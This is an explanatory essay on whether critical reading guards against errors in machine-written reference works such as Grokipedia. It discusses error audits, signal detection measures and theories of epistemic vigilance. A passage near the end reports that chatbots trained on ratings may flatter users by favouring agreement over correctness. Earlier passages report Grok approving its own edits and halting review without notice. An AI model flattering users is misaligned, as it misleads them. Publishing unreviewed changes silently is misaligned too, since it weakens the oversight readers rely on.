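# Does critical reading protect people from fluent but unreliable machine-written reference works?

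## What critical reading would have to protect against

A machine-written reference work is a factual text for consultation, such as an encyclopedia article or a guide, written mostly by a language model. The best-known example is Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. xAI's language model, Grok, writes and revises the articles. Chatbots constantly produce smaller works of the same kind. Someone who asks one for the background to a war or a medicine gets an article written on the spot, which no editor has seen.

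Machine-written reference works of this kind are fluent, but some of what they contain is false. Many people still expect to use them safely because they read critically. Critical reading means reading to judge whether claims are true and well supported, using the text and one's own knowledge. It often leads readers to discount a claim, which means giving it less weight because its source or content is doubtful. They may reject the claim entirely or keep it with some doubt.

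Psychologists use the term epistemic vigilance for the mechanisms by which people filter what others tell them. Filtering an encyclopedia article takes several abilities: judging who wrote it, comparing its claims with what one already knows, resisting prose that merely reads well, remembering later where a claim came from, recognizing the limits of one's own knowledge, and checking other sources. A person can be good at one of these and poor at another. How much protection they give also depends on what counts as protection and on the number and kind of errors in the text.

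### Four outcomes

Researchers who study readers' defences measure at least four outcomes. Readers may trust a text less, which a rating scale can capture. They may spot an error, marking a particular claim as wrong or doubtful. They may avoid using the error when they later face a related question; if they instead repeat the false claim in their answers or use it in their reasoning, this is called misinformation reliance. And they may look the claim up in another source.

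Bill Adair founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact and teaches journalism at Duke University. According to one of Grokipedia's two entries on him, he also spent 19 years in minor league baseball and briefly managed the Chicago White Sox in 1970. He did neither. Adair (2026) explains in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* that Grok had combined him with another Bill Adair, who died in 2002.

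A reader who thinks poorly of Grokipedia and gives it a low rating in a survey may still, a month later, repeat to a friend its false claim that PolitiFact's founder once managed the White Sox. A baseball fan who trusts the site completely may spot the mistake immediately. Another reader may doubt the claim and ask a chatbot, whose answer may itself rest on Grokipedia. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) cites a count of roughly 356,000 references to the site in the answers of AI systems, compared with some 25 million to Wikipedia. A reader who skims the entry, notices nothing and forgets it will do perfectly on any later test of reliance without having been vigilant.

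A result on one outcome does not carry over to the others. Trust is the easiest outcome to measure and the least directly connected to harm, because a person can distrust a publication in general and still absorb its specific claims. Looking things up helps only with the claims a reader chooses to check, which will be few in an article of several thousand words. Even a reader who spots an error may later remember the claim and forget that it was wrong.

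### Discernment and suspicion

A reader who doubts more claims may be worse at telling which ones are false. Suppose an article makes 100 claims, 5 of them false. Reader A flags 60% of the false claims as doubtful and 40% of the true ones. Reader B also flags 60% of the false claims, but only 20% of the true ones. Both catch three of the five false claims, but Reader A raises 41 flags, 38 of them on true claims, while Reader B raises 22, 19 of them on true claims. Anyone counting doubts would call Reader A more critical, even though Reader A catches no more errors and wrongly doubts twice as many true claims.

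Signal detection theory, a standard framework for judgements of this kind, gives the difference a number. Call the share of false claims that a reader flags the hit rate, and the share of true claims that the reader flags the false-alarm rate. Discernment, the ability to tell false claims from true ones, is then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, larger shares become positive and smaller ones negative. For Reader A, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.40) is −0.253, which makes d′ about 0.51. For Reader B, z(0.20) is −0.842, and d′ comes to about 1.10. A reader who flags true and false claims equally often has a d′ of zero.

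Response bias is a reader's general readiness to flag a claim, whether it is true or false. The usual measure is c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], which falls as a reader becomes more suspicious. It is 0 for Reader A and about 0.29 for Reader B. If a warning that the article is machine-written raised Reader B's suspicion without changing discernment, Reader B might flag 80% of the false claims and 40% of the true ones. Then c would drop to −0.29, while d′ would stay at 1.10.

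| | Reader A | Reader B | Reader B after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged, of 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| True claims flagged, of 95 | 38 | 19 | 38 |
| Correct flags | 3 of 41 | 3 of 22 | 4 of 42 |
| False claims among those accepted | 2 of 59 | 2 of 78 | 1 of 58 |
| d′ | 0.51 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

After the warning, Reader B catches one more falsehood but also doubts 19 more truths. That may be worthwhile for a drug dose, but it probably isn't for someone who opened an encyclopedia to learn something. The benefit also depends on Reader B already having some ability to tell true claims from false ones. A third reader, who flags 60% of true and false claims alike, raises 60 flags, three of them correct, and accepts 40 claims, two of them false. Two in 40 is 5%, the same error rate as the article. A general increase in suspicion is therefore not protection, because the claims this reader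 still believes are no more accurate than if they had accepted everything, and there are far fewer of them.

If experimenters present only false claims and count rejections, they will mistake the effect of Reader B's warning for an improvement in skill. They need to include true claims as well.

Professional fact-checkers can also mistake a correct statement for an error. *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia* (Tuquero, 2025), a review for PolitiFact, originally counted Grokipedia's statement that the Nobel Prize in Physics comes first at the award ceremony as an error. Physics does traditionally come first, and PolitiFact withdrew the charge three weeks later.

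### Grokipedia

Grokipedia is the main case here because it is large and public and outsiders have examined it closely. It opened on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 entries, about 12% of the number in English Wikipedia. Musk said that his team had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's top million articles and "add, modify and delete". Readers cannot edit the text. According to EDMO, the European Digital Media Observatory, registered users can suggest changes, which Grok reviews, and articles carry the caption "fact-checked by Grok" with the number of weeks since the check. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reported, from an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center, that by early 2026 Grok was both proposing and approving most of the edits.

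The site has since grown to more than 6 million articles, but it went five months without updating them. DiResta and Robertson examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found no decision on an edit later than April 2026; 13,002 suggestions were still pending. The entry on SpaceX did not mention the company's stock market flotation of 12 June, although several users had pointed it out. The pages carried no notice that updates had stopped. Updates resumed in late September, and version 0.3 followed on the 30th.

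Some Grokipedia entries are more machine-written than others. For *What did Elon change?* (2025), Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded 99.8% of the site in its first days and compared it with Wikipedia. (Triedman is a part-time contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise but did this work independently.) About 56% of the entries carried a notice that they derived from Wikipedia, and these closely matched their originals, with an average similarity of 0.90 on a measure of shared meaning. The rest scored 0.77. Rewriting was more common among the most-edited topics, where 66% of nearly 18,000 articles were extensively rewritten, according to Trinity College Dublin's summary of later work, *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026).

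In Triedman and Mantzarlis's comparison, articles are most similar to Wikipedia in the introduction and become steadily less similar as they go on. A reader who checks the first few paragraphs, finds them sound and trusts the rest of the article has checked the part that draws most on human editors' work.

Grokipedia cites less reliable sources than Wikipedia does. Wikipedia's editors keep a list of outlets they rate as generally reliable, generally unreliable or blacklisted. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that generally reliable outlets make up 7.7% of Grokipedia's citations and 12.7% of Wikipedia's, while generally unreliable ones make up 5.4% and 2.9%. About 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles cite at least one blacklisted source, nine times Wikipedia's share. Grokipedia does cite the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times, as was widely reported, but those citations are a tiny fraction of the total.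 The list reflects the norms of Wikipedia's own community, so Triedman and Mantzarlis repeated the comparison with independent ratings of news sites and again found Grokipedia's sources less reliable.

Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025), in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, compared 17,790 pairs of articles on heavily edited topics. Grokipedia's articles averaged 7,662 words and Wikipedia's 6,280. A standard readability formula put Grokipedia's articles at grade 14.5, which is university level, and Wikipedia's at grade 10.7. Grokipedia's articles had 20.8 references per 1,000 words, compared with 35.0 in Wikipedia's, and about 24 links, compared with 357.

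These measurements come from version 0.1. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of political slant in 1,394 pairs of articles, found version 0.2 much less wordy, so the length figures are out of date. The sourcing pattern has held up better. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) examined 200 articles on core topics, collected in September 2026, and again found fewer citations per 1,000 words than in Wikipedia, and a lower share of academic sources in 88% of the pairs.

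Measuring Grokipedia's error rate requires checking its claims, because neither the quality of its sources nor its similarity to Wikipedia shows whether a claim is true. A blacklisted website can be right about a date that a good newspaper gets wrong. Grokipedia's entry on an Indian power station repeats a slip from Wikipedia's ("Commissioned on 1996"), while Triedman and Mantzarlis judge its rewritten entry on the actress Ellen David more useful than the original. Yasseri and Mohammadi state that their measures do not assess factual accuracy.

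### How often the claims are wrong

In the largest check of this kind, *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then audited samples of them. They audited Grokipedia in the same way, using its entries on 1,000 of the most-edited subjects in Wikipedia. A judge model, GPT-4.1-nano, extracts up to ten claims from each article, each a single checkable statement about the subject. The procedure then retrieves evidence from either Wikipedia or 133 selected websites, such as government pages, academic publishers and other encyclopedias. The search uses only the subject's name, so that the article's wording cannot bias the results in its favour. The judge labels each claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable.

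| Articles and evidence | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grokipedia, most-edited subjects, against Wikipedia | 79.1% | 1.8% | 19.1% |
| The same, against selected websites | 73.4% | 1.7% | 24.9% |
| LLMpedia, same subjects, against Wikipedia | 86.0% | 0.8% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, random subjects, against Wikipedia | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, subjects missing from Wikipedia, against selected websites | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

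Fewer than two claims in a hundred contradict the evidence, which is low for a reader who expects a machine to make things up in every paragraph. The real share of false claims may be higher, because "unverifiable" claims include plausible inventions as well as true claims that the evidence doesn't mention. For Grokipedia, it lies between about 2% and 21%. If the unverifiable claims were false as often as the ones that Wikipedia confirmed or contradicted, the total would be around 2.7%. That estimate is probably too low, because obscure details are harder for a model to get right.

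As the model moved to subjects further from its starting article, the supported share of claims fell from 94% to 56%, while the refuted share stayed at 2% or below. Saeed and Razniewski lean towards the charitable reading that the evidence runs out while the model's knowledge holds up. In some cases this is clearly right. On a page about a computational linguistics conference, Wikipedia confirmed only four of ten claims, and the selected websites then confirmed five of the other six. But a model that invented details about minor subjects would produce much the same pattern, because nobody has published anything that would refute them. In *LLMPEDIA*, a later paper on the public website, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) concede that the evidence cannot distinguish obscure knowledge from plausible invention.

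The small numbers are also uncertain because the judge makes mistakes. When a human annotator checked 99 of its verdicts, the two agreed on about nine in ten of those labelled supported or unverifiable. An error rate of about one in ten is several times the refuted share of 1.8%. The errors seem to run in both directions, since the judge labelled 33 of the 99 claims refuted and the annotator labelled only 24. Ten claims are also a small sample of an article that averages 7,400 words, and the extraction rule leaves out opinions and hedged statements.

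People who check articles about themselves find more errors. Adair counted 32 in the 5,600 words of the Grokipedia entry that is actually about him, and none in Wikipedia's 700 words. If the Grokipedia entry makes a checkable claim every twenty words or so, more than one claim in ten was wrong. That is a rough guess from a single article, and people whose entries are accurate have less reason to publish a review. Still, the subject of an article knows things that no public source records, and can settle claims that an outside auditor would have to leave open.

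Saeed and Razniewski compared GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3, two models with downloadable weights. On subjects that all three had chosen to write about, Wikipedia supported 88.6% of GPT-5-mini's claims, 85.8% of DeepSeek-V3's and 79.1% of Llama 3.3's. On samples from outside that shared set, the figures dropped to 78.6%, 77.6% and 64.5%. When the researchers assigned the topics, the judge found fewer than 3% of each model's claims refuted, and the models differed mostly in how many claims it could not verify. The tests ran between January and March 2026, on models that were well behind the strongest ones by the end of that year. Newer flagship models, or models that search the web as they write, may do better. The Grokipedia figures also predate version 0.3.

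Reference works written by people also contain errors. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026) recounts that in 2005 the journal Nature gave experts a set of articles from Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica, and they found about the same number of errors in each. The exercise was informal, and a count of errors in whole articles can't be converted into the share of claims that are wrong. It is used here only as a historical comparison, to show that professional editing did not eliminate errors either.

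As an article's error rate falls, a smaller share of the reader's flags will be correct, unless the reader's discernment also improves. In the worked example, 5% of the claims were false and about one in seven of Reader B's flags was correct. If Reader B read an article in which 1.8% of the claims were false, with the same discernment and readiness to doubt, only about one flag in nineteen would be correct. A reader whose doubts are groundless eighteen times out of nineteen has good reason to stop checking them, and would then accept the remaining false claims along with the true ones.

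### Kinds of error

The plainest kind of error is a wrong detail. The Irish news site The Journal found that Grokipedia's article on the 2023 knife attack in Parnell Square, Dublin, gave a completely different name for the man prosecutors had charged. The wrong details in Adair's entry included an award from Manhattan College and a claim that PolitiFact had begun by checking a mayoral race in Tampa. A reader who didn't already know the facts would see nothing odd in these sentences.

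Mike Caulfield, who writes about checking information online, advises against assuming that all such mistakes are hallucinations, meaning details that a model made up. Adair's tally supports this advice, since only seven of the 32 errors seemed to have no source. The baseball entry's claims about minor league seasons, for example, are probably accurate statements about the other Bill Adair. A reader who looked up one of those seasons would find it confirmed, but the check would not reveal that the entry had the wrong man.

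An article can also cite a source that doesn't support its claim, even when the claim is true, and a reader who sees only that a footnote exists will miss the problem. Grokipedia's article on the Canadian singer Feist followed Wikipedia's but added a line about her father's death in May 2021. The citation led Tuquero to a ranking of Canadian indie rock songs that Vice magazine had published in 2017, when the father was still alive, so it could not have supported the line whether or not the date was right. In other entries, Tuquero found a citation to the wrong chapter of Clausewitz, and Instagram reels in the reference list of an article about an Adele song. Invented references may be less common than this kind of mismatch. Yasseri and Mohammadi cite a test in which Grok made up no references, but roughly 40% of those it gave had incomplete or inaccurate details.

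Sometimes the supposed source does not exist. Charlie Savage, a reporter at The New York Times, found that Grokipedia had the basic facts of his career right but added politically slanted falsehoods (Savage, 2026, *Grokipedia’s Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)*). One concerned an article he had never written, dated before the plea agreement it supposedly discussed. Grok eventually approved deleting the claim after a user submitted Savage's own blog post and a Justice Department press release that settled the chronology (Savage, 2026, *Fixing Grokipedia’s Fake News*). The falsehood was detectable in principle from public dates, but removing it took Savage, a helper and more than one attempt.

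Omission is harder to defend against, because there is no sentence to doubt. In November 2025 Grokipedia's entry on Musk left out his arm gesture from that January, which many viewers had taken for a Nazi salute and which Wikipedia's article covers. The calculation with 100 claims doesn't account for such omissions, because it covers only the claims an article makes. A reader who judged every one of those claims correctly would still come away misinformed. Tuquero reports that Grokipedia often removes context from the Wikipedia text it adapts. It can also drop references. Its article "Monday" was a 96% match with Wikipedia's but had lost all 22 references. Human-written articles have omissions too. Adair complains that Wikipedia's error-free article about him contains no criticism of his work, and he credits Grokipedia with adding content and context that Wikipedia often lacks.

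Finally, checking an article line by line may not protect a reader from slant, because an article can be slanted even when every claim in it is correct. On the whole, Grokipedia's news sources lean left, as Wikipedia's do, but on religion, history, literature and art they are to the right of Wikipedia's, according to Trinity College Dublin. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* summarises earlier studies that describe the difference in framing as modest but consistent. The clearest evidence that slant and accuracy can vary independently comes from an LLMpedia experiment in which Saeed and Razniewski instructed their models to write as a left-leaning, a conservative or a neutral scientific editor, then audited the results. On Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, the left-leaning articles used words such as "plunder" and "dispossession" far more often, while the conservative ones used the language of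 development. Precision, the share of supported claims among those that the evidence could settle, differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between any two editor personas using the same model on the same topic.

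## How people are thought to filter what they are told

Readers come to a machine-written article with habits of trust they formed with other people. The best-known theory of those habits comes from the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and six collaborators. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) argues that the mechanisms people use to filter what they are told run alongside ordinary understanding.

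### Why communication needs a filter

Other people are wrong no more often than the listener is, and they know things the listener doesn't, so blindly relying on their competence would usually benefit the listener. The danger is that speakers' interests can differ from listeners'. Listeners want true and relevant information, but speakers want to have some effect on listeners, and a falsehood sometimes achieves that better than the truth. If listeners believed everything, speakers could exploit them until listening was no longer worthwhile. Since people still talk and listen, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners can adjust their trust well enough to benefit on average.

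They compare vigilance to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but each keeps track of where the others are heading, mostly without noticing, and becomes more alert when someone behaves oddly. Vigilance is the opposite of blind trust, but a vigilant listener may still trust most of what people say.

### Judging the source

Source vigilance means judging whether a speaker is reliable. A reliable speaker must be competent, meaning they have genuine information on the topic, and benevolent, meaning they intend to share it. A speaker can fail to be benevolent through malice or through indifference to whether a statement is true. Both competence and benevolence depend on the situation. Sperber and colleagues give the example of a friend who is a good guide to Japanese prints except when selling one.

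Judging every speaker afresh on every topic would take too much effort, so people often rely on quick general impressions. Sperber and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated the trustworthiness of faces they had seen for a tenth of a second. The ratings correlated at 0.73 with those of people who could look for as long as they liked. This shows that the impressions are fast and stable, but the philosopher Kourken Michaelian objects that it does not show they are accurate (in *The Evolution of Testimony*, 2013).

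The evidence from children is better. Three-year-olds already prefer informants who have been accurate before, and by age four children expect a dishonest informant to say false things. When experimenters told children in advance that a puppet was a "big liar", three-year-olds still tended to believe it, while older children inferred the opposite of what it said. In the related studies of competence, the children could watch the informants get things right or wrong. Michaelian points out that none of this shows that children can pick out an unreliable informant without such help. Similarly, a reader who has heard about Grokipedia's record may sensibly discount what it says, but still be unable to tell from the page alone that it is unreliable.

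### Judging the content

Content vigilance means judging what is said. A few claims, such as logical contradictions, can be rejected without outside knowledge. Most have to be compared with what the listener already believes, and nobody can compare a new claim with everything they know. Sperber and colleagues propose a process that takes less effort. A listener has to recall some background knowledge to understand a sentence. If the new claim conflicts with that knowledge, the listener notices the conflict while understanding the sentence and then starts to assess the claim.

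Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor and know that medical training takes many years, and Lucy tells you that he is 22. You can't believe all three, so you have to doubt either Lucy or your belief about Gil's job, depending on how much you trust each. If Lucy is unreliable, you reject what she says. If she is an authority and you were only guessing about Gil, you change your mind about his job. If you are confident of both, you will probably have to think consciously about the conflict.

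Readers therefore judge source and content together, and trust in the source matters most when they don't know enough to judge the content themselves. In *When does source information help?* (2020), participants rated statements attributed to more or less competent sources. They were more likely to rate a statement as true when it came from a competent source, but the effect was much larger for statements whose truth was uncertain than for those that were true or false.

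Content vigilance also includes evaluating arguments. A speaker who expects disbelief can give reasons, and the listener can check whether the conclusion follows from premises they accept without having to trust the speaker. Sperber and his colleague Hugo Mercier think that human reasoning exists largely to produce and evaluate such arguments, which would explain why people are so good at finding arguments for their own side. According to *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs*, people tend to reject claims that clash with their existing beliefs, but a good argument can overcome this resistance.

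### Do people doubt too much or too little?

If people reject by default what doesn't fit their beliefs, we would expect them to often reject things that are true. Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people err more by rejecting truths than by accepting falsehoods. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) summarises some of the supporting evidence, including that campaigns of propaganda, advertising and religious conversion have mostly failed.

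The largest test of the claim covers news. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 papers in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false news, with nearly all the false news identified by fact-checkers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the unweighted average rating was 0.60 for true items and 0.36 for false ones. The gap of 0.24 measures discernment. A perfect judge would have rated true items 1 and false items 0, so participants were off by 0.40 on true news and 0.36 on false news. Pfänder and Altay call the difference between these errors, 0.04, scepticism bias.

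In the full analysis, discernment was large (1.12 standard deviations) and scepticism bias was small (0.32). Of the 303 estimates, 298 showed positive discernment and 203 showed positive scepticism bias. Where individual ratings were available, about 80% of participants rated true news as more accurate than false news. This is good evidence that ordinary people can filter what they are told, at least when an experimenter asks them to judge accuracy.

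Mercier's claim holds in these data, but the result depends on how researchers chose the headlines. In three of the papers, researchers collected headlines automatically from news outlets and had people rate them soon after publication. The 10,170 participants, all in the United States, showed less discernment than average and erred towards believing too much. Errors in an encyclopedia are probably closer to this automatic sample, because nobody selected them for having caught a fact-checker's attention. Fact-checked false news also tends to be more surprising and sensational than true news, which helps people spot it, whereas a wrong college in a journalist's biography is neither surprising nor sensational.

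People can also reject more truths than they accept falsehoods without filtering out any falsehoods. Suppose an article makes 100 claims, two of them false, and a reader believes both false claims but rejects 5% of the true ones. That reader wrongly rejects about five claims and wrongly accepts two, and so looks too sceptical despite catching neither falsehood. Pfänder and Altay avoid this problem by comparing how badly people judge true and false news, but it matters to anyone reassured by the general claim that people are hard to fool.

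Pfänder and Altay found that participants were sceptical of news that went against their politics, but showed no clear bias towards belief or doubt when the news suited them. Participants were no better at telling true headlines from false ones, and no more sceptical, in studies that displayed the source than in studies that did not. Pfänder and Altay suggest that people may protect themselves mainly by avoiding outlets they distrust. That would not help someone who has already opened the article, or who receives its contents through a chatbot.

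### Does understanding a claim mean believing it?

Sperber and colleagues hold that a listener can understand a claim without accepting it. Descartes likewise thought that the mind first holds an idea neutrally and then judges it true or false. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert disagrees. He follows Spinoza, who thought that people accept a claim in the act of understanding it and need a further step to reject it. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, compare the mind to a library that labels only fiction, so a new novel looks like a work of fact until someone labels it.

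The two views predict different results only if something stops people before they finish processing a statement, so Gilbert and colleagues interrupted them. Thirty-five students read statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", which supposedly translated words from the Hopi language. The experimenters had made up the words so nobody could judge the statements from prior knowledge. After most statements, the word "true" or "false" appeared. Sometimes a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the student had to press a button. At the end, the students said which statements had been true.

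| | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| True statements correctly identified | 55% | 58% |
| False statements correctly identified | 55% | 35% |
| True statements remembered as false | 22% | 17% |
| False statements remembered as true | 21% | 33% |

Interruption hurt the students' memory only for false statements, as Spinoza's view predicts. The students called statements they had never seen "false" more often than "true" (8% against 3%), so they were not simply answering "true" whenever they had no memory of a statement. But the experiment was small, with only two interrupted false statements per student, and the rise from 21% to 33% fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

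A later experiment suggests that the effect can change decisions. Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, gave participants crime reports with false statements labelled as false, and asked them to recommend a prison sentence. Some participants had to watch a stream of numbers for the digit 5 as well. According to an essay on Read the Sequences, a site that collects Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, these participants recommended 5.83 years when the false statements excused the crime, and nearly twice as long when they made it look worse. Participants with no second task recommended 6.03 and 7.03 years respectively.

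*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* applies this account to reading online and suggests that stress and time pressure may leave people stuck at the stage of automatic acceptance. If so, someone skimming a chatbot's answer between other tasks would be in much the same position as the busy participants.

Sperber and colleagues reply that Gilbert's statements were irrelevant to the students. Nothing follows from learning that a twyrin isn't a doctor, so the students had no reason to spend effort on it. If they had to guess later, "true" was a reasonable guess about something that someone had asserted. But learning that "Patrick is a good father" is false tells you a good deal about Patrick. In 2005 Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment with statements whose falsity would be informative like this, and automatic acceptance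 disappeared.

Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann, in *You don't have to believe everything you read* (2009), found that readers can reject false assertions quickly and efficiently when they have relevant knowledge. Gilbert's participants had no such knowledge to use because his experiment deliberately relied on made-up words.

The dispute isn't over. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum has defended Spinoza's view that thinking a claim means believing it (Mandelbaum, 2014). In *Processing of veracity cues*, a recent study of memory for connected accounts of events, participants again mistook information labelled false for true information more often than the reverse, but the results only partly support Spinoza's view.

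Neither reply to Gilbert covers many of the claims in reference works. Hasson's result applies to claims whose falsity would matter to the reader, and Richter's to subjects the reader knows about. An encyclopedia article on an unfamiliar subject is full of claims that meet neither condition, and these are more like the Hopi vocabulary than the example of Patrick. If an article gives the wrong date for an award to someone readers have never heard of, most of them know nothing that conflicts with it and would learn little from hearing that it was wrong.

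False claims in a machine-written reference work are also harder to reject than the statements in Gilbert's experiments, because nothing on the page labels them as false. On Gilbert's account, the reader believes the claim at once and never takes it back. On Sperber's account, the reader understands it, finds no reason to doubt it and then accepts it. The reader ends up with the same false belief either way, so the order of the mental steps matters less than it seems.

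### Honest speakers or watchful listeners

Even people who are trying to catch a lie do little better than chance. According to Michaelian's review of the research, they judge correctly about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They look for the wrong signs, such as an averted gaze. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64% of people said that liars look away. Of 46 studies that checked, five found that liars avert their gaze more than truthful people, six found the reverse, and 35 found no relation. Graham concludes in *Deception detection research* that the evidence refutes the popular belief that visible cues give liars away.

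Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, explains these results with truth-default theory, the idea that people assume others are honest until something prompts suspicion. Their accuracy therefore depends on how many of the messages are honest. For example, a listener who believes 70% of true statements and 62% of lies will be right 54% of the time if half the statements are lies. If only a tenth are lies, the same listener will be right 67% of the time, despite being no better at spotting them. Similarly, a reader who believes every claim in an article will be right on 98% of them if 2% are false.

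Levine also argues that people detect lies slightly better than chance because a few liars are so obvious that nearly everyone catches them, while the rest are undetectable. Michaelian illustrates this with a true-or-false test of 100 questions. If ten questions are so easy that everyone gets them right and the other 90 are so hard that everyone guesses, the average score will be 55, whatever the students' ability. Errors in text may follow a similar pattern. If they do, readers will catch the absurd ones and miss the ordinary ones, and the number they catch will depend more on the article than on how critically they read.

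If listeners are this poor at detecting lies, something else must keep communication reliable, and Michaelian argues that it is the fact that speakers are mostly honest. Lying risks punishment, makes most people feel guilty and takes mental effort, since a liar has to suppress the truth and keep the story consistent. Most people therefore lie rarely, and believing them by default takes little effort and usually works. Michaelian gives vigilance a smaller role. When a speaker behaves strangely, a listener may start to scrutinise them deliberately, and then often succeeds in detecting lies.

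Sperber (2013), in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant*, replies that speakers are honest largely because vigilant listeners would notice if they weren't. He and Michaelian disagree partly about what counts as vigilance. Michaelian accepts that people often discover a lie later, from physical evidence or from someone else, and that the fear of this keeps speakers honest. But he uses "vigilance" only for catching a lie as it is told.

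Neither account fits a language model well. A model feels no guilt about a false sentence and produces one as easily as a true one, so Michaelian's reasons for expecting honesty don't apply. It also lacks the fear of scrutiny that Sperber attributes to speakers. The company that runs it may have that fear, but only if readers find the errors. Both philosophers were mainly arguing about lies, whereas most errors in a machine-written article are failures of competence. Michaelian deliberately leaves competence aside, though he suspects that vigilance adds little there because people are generally competent about the things they report. That may not be true of a model writing about an obscure subject.

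### The argument that machine text slips past the filter

Andrew Maynard, who studies the social effects of technology at Arizona State University, hypothesizes that chatbots display what he calls honest non-signals, which are real features, such as fluency and helpfulness, that a listener could use to judge a human speaker but that are much less informative about a machine. A person who explains a difficult subject fluently has usually studied it, whereas a language model is fluent whether or not it has the facts right. Because the model's fluency is real, the listener has no deception to detect.

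Part of the argument is that people are less guarded with a chatbot than with a salesman because they know about the salesman's commission, while the chatbot has no visible interests. But a disinterested source can still be incompetent or indifferent to the truth, and on Sperber's definition indifference is a failure of benevolence, just as malice is. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe language models as systems with no stake in whether their output is true. If they are right, a chatbot's apparent lack of motive should not reassure anyone.

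The companies behind the models do have interests, as Maynard acknowledges, and readers of Grokipedia can easily find out that it belongs to Elon Musk. Training can also produce something that works like a motive. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Maynard cites research in which both human raters and the automated systems used in training sometimes rated a well-written answer that agreed with the user above a correct one. A chatbot trained this way may flatter its users without any plan to do so. This problem is more serious in a conversation than in an encyclopedia article, because the article is the same for every reader.

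People who are caught misinforming others damage their reputations, and listeners can remember who was wrong. Quattrociocchi and colleagues stress that a model faces no such consequences for its errors. Readers can keep a record of a website's mistakes as easily as a person's, though, so this difference matters less than it seems. The puppet experiments suggest that even young children use such a record once they have it. Compiling the record is the harder problem, because readers don't notice many of the errors, as Maynard points out, and a new version of the model may make different ones.

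Maynard and Quattrociocchi's group also argue that language models sound equally confident whether they are right or wrong. People rely on confidence when judging what they are told. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a mock trial in which jurors found more confident witnesses more credible, and another experiment in which people believed a confident eyewitness over a cautious one until they learned from experience to discount misplaced confidence. They also claim that language models cannot monitor their own uncertainty and must always produce an answer. That claim is too strong as a description of what users see, because chatbots sometimes express doubt or decline to answer. Whether or not a model can monitor its own uncertainty, its expressions of doubt help readers only if they appear where the errors are.

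The argument from confidence is weaker still for reference works. Encyclopedias written by people also use a confident tone throughout, so their readers have never been able to tell from the writing when an author was unsure. But readers could assume that an editor had removed the sentences nobody was sure of. A machine-written article has the same tone, but it may not have been edited in this way.

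The strongest part of the argument, that signs of competence no longer track accuracy, needs qualifying. Good prose may still distinguish an encyclopedia article from a careless forum post, and the audits of Grokipedia found that few of its claims contradicted the evidence. Polish could therefore be a fair guide to an article's average quality without showing which sentences are false, which is what a critical reader needs to know. The made-up details in Charlie Savage's entry, for example, were written in the same style as the accurate ones.

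Maynard acknowledges that the hypothesis has little direct evidence so far. He cites an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues with nearly 77,000 participants and 19 language models, in which AI-written messages changed people's attitudes more than human-written ones. But the experiment measured short-term changes of opinion, and a message can persuade people with good arguments, which content vigilance is supposed to allow. Maynard also expects the effect to weaken when users have been warned, know the subject well or compare the answer with other sources. If people have learned much of their vigilance, as they learned to distrust advertising, they can learn to judge chatbots better too.

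Maynard speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable than others, which he calls the "intelligent user trap". They use AI more, so they meet more of its errors. They trust themselves to notice problems, so they may check less. A programmer who watches for invented function names may miss how a chatbot has framed the whole problem. Clever people may also be better at finding reasons for a belief they got from a chatbot. Nobody has tested this directly, and Maynard notes that heavy use could equally make people better judges.

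The closest evidence weighs against this prediction. Max Planck Society's *Educated but easily fooled?* describes a meta-analysis of 31 American studies in which people with stronger analytical thinking skills were better at telling true news from false, while education made no significant difference. But the studies used news items, and the participants knew that some might be false. The prediction is about people who have stopped looking for errors, so it could still be right about someone who uses a chatbot all day and trusts it.

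### Checks that need no speaker

The best reply to Maynard is that content vigilance doesn't depend on there being a speaker, since a contradiction can be detected whoever or whatever wrote it. Grokipedia's entry on the singer Feist, for example, cites a 2017 article for a claim about a death in 2021, and a reader doesn't need to know how language models work to see that the article can't support the claim. Readers can also judge whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises without knowing the author's motives. Quattrociocchi and colleagues fear that readers will accept plausible wording instead of evaluating the claims, but a reader who knows the subject can still evaluate them.

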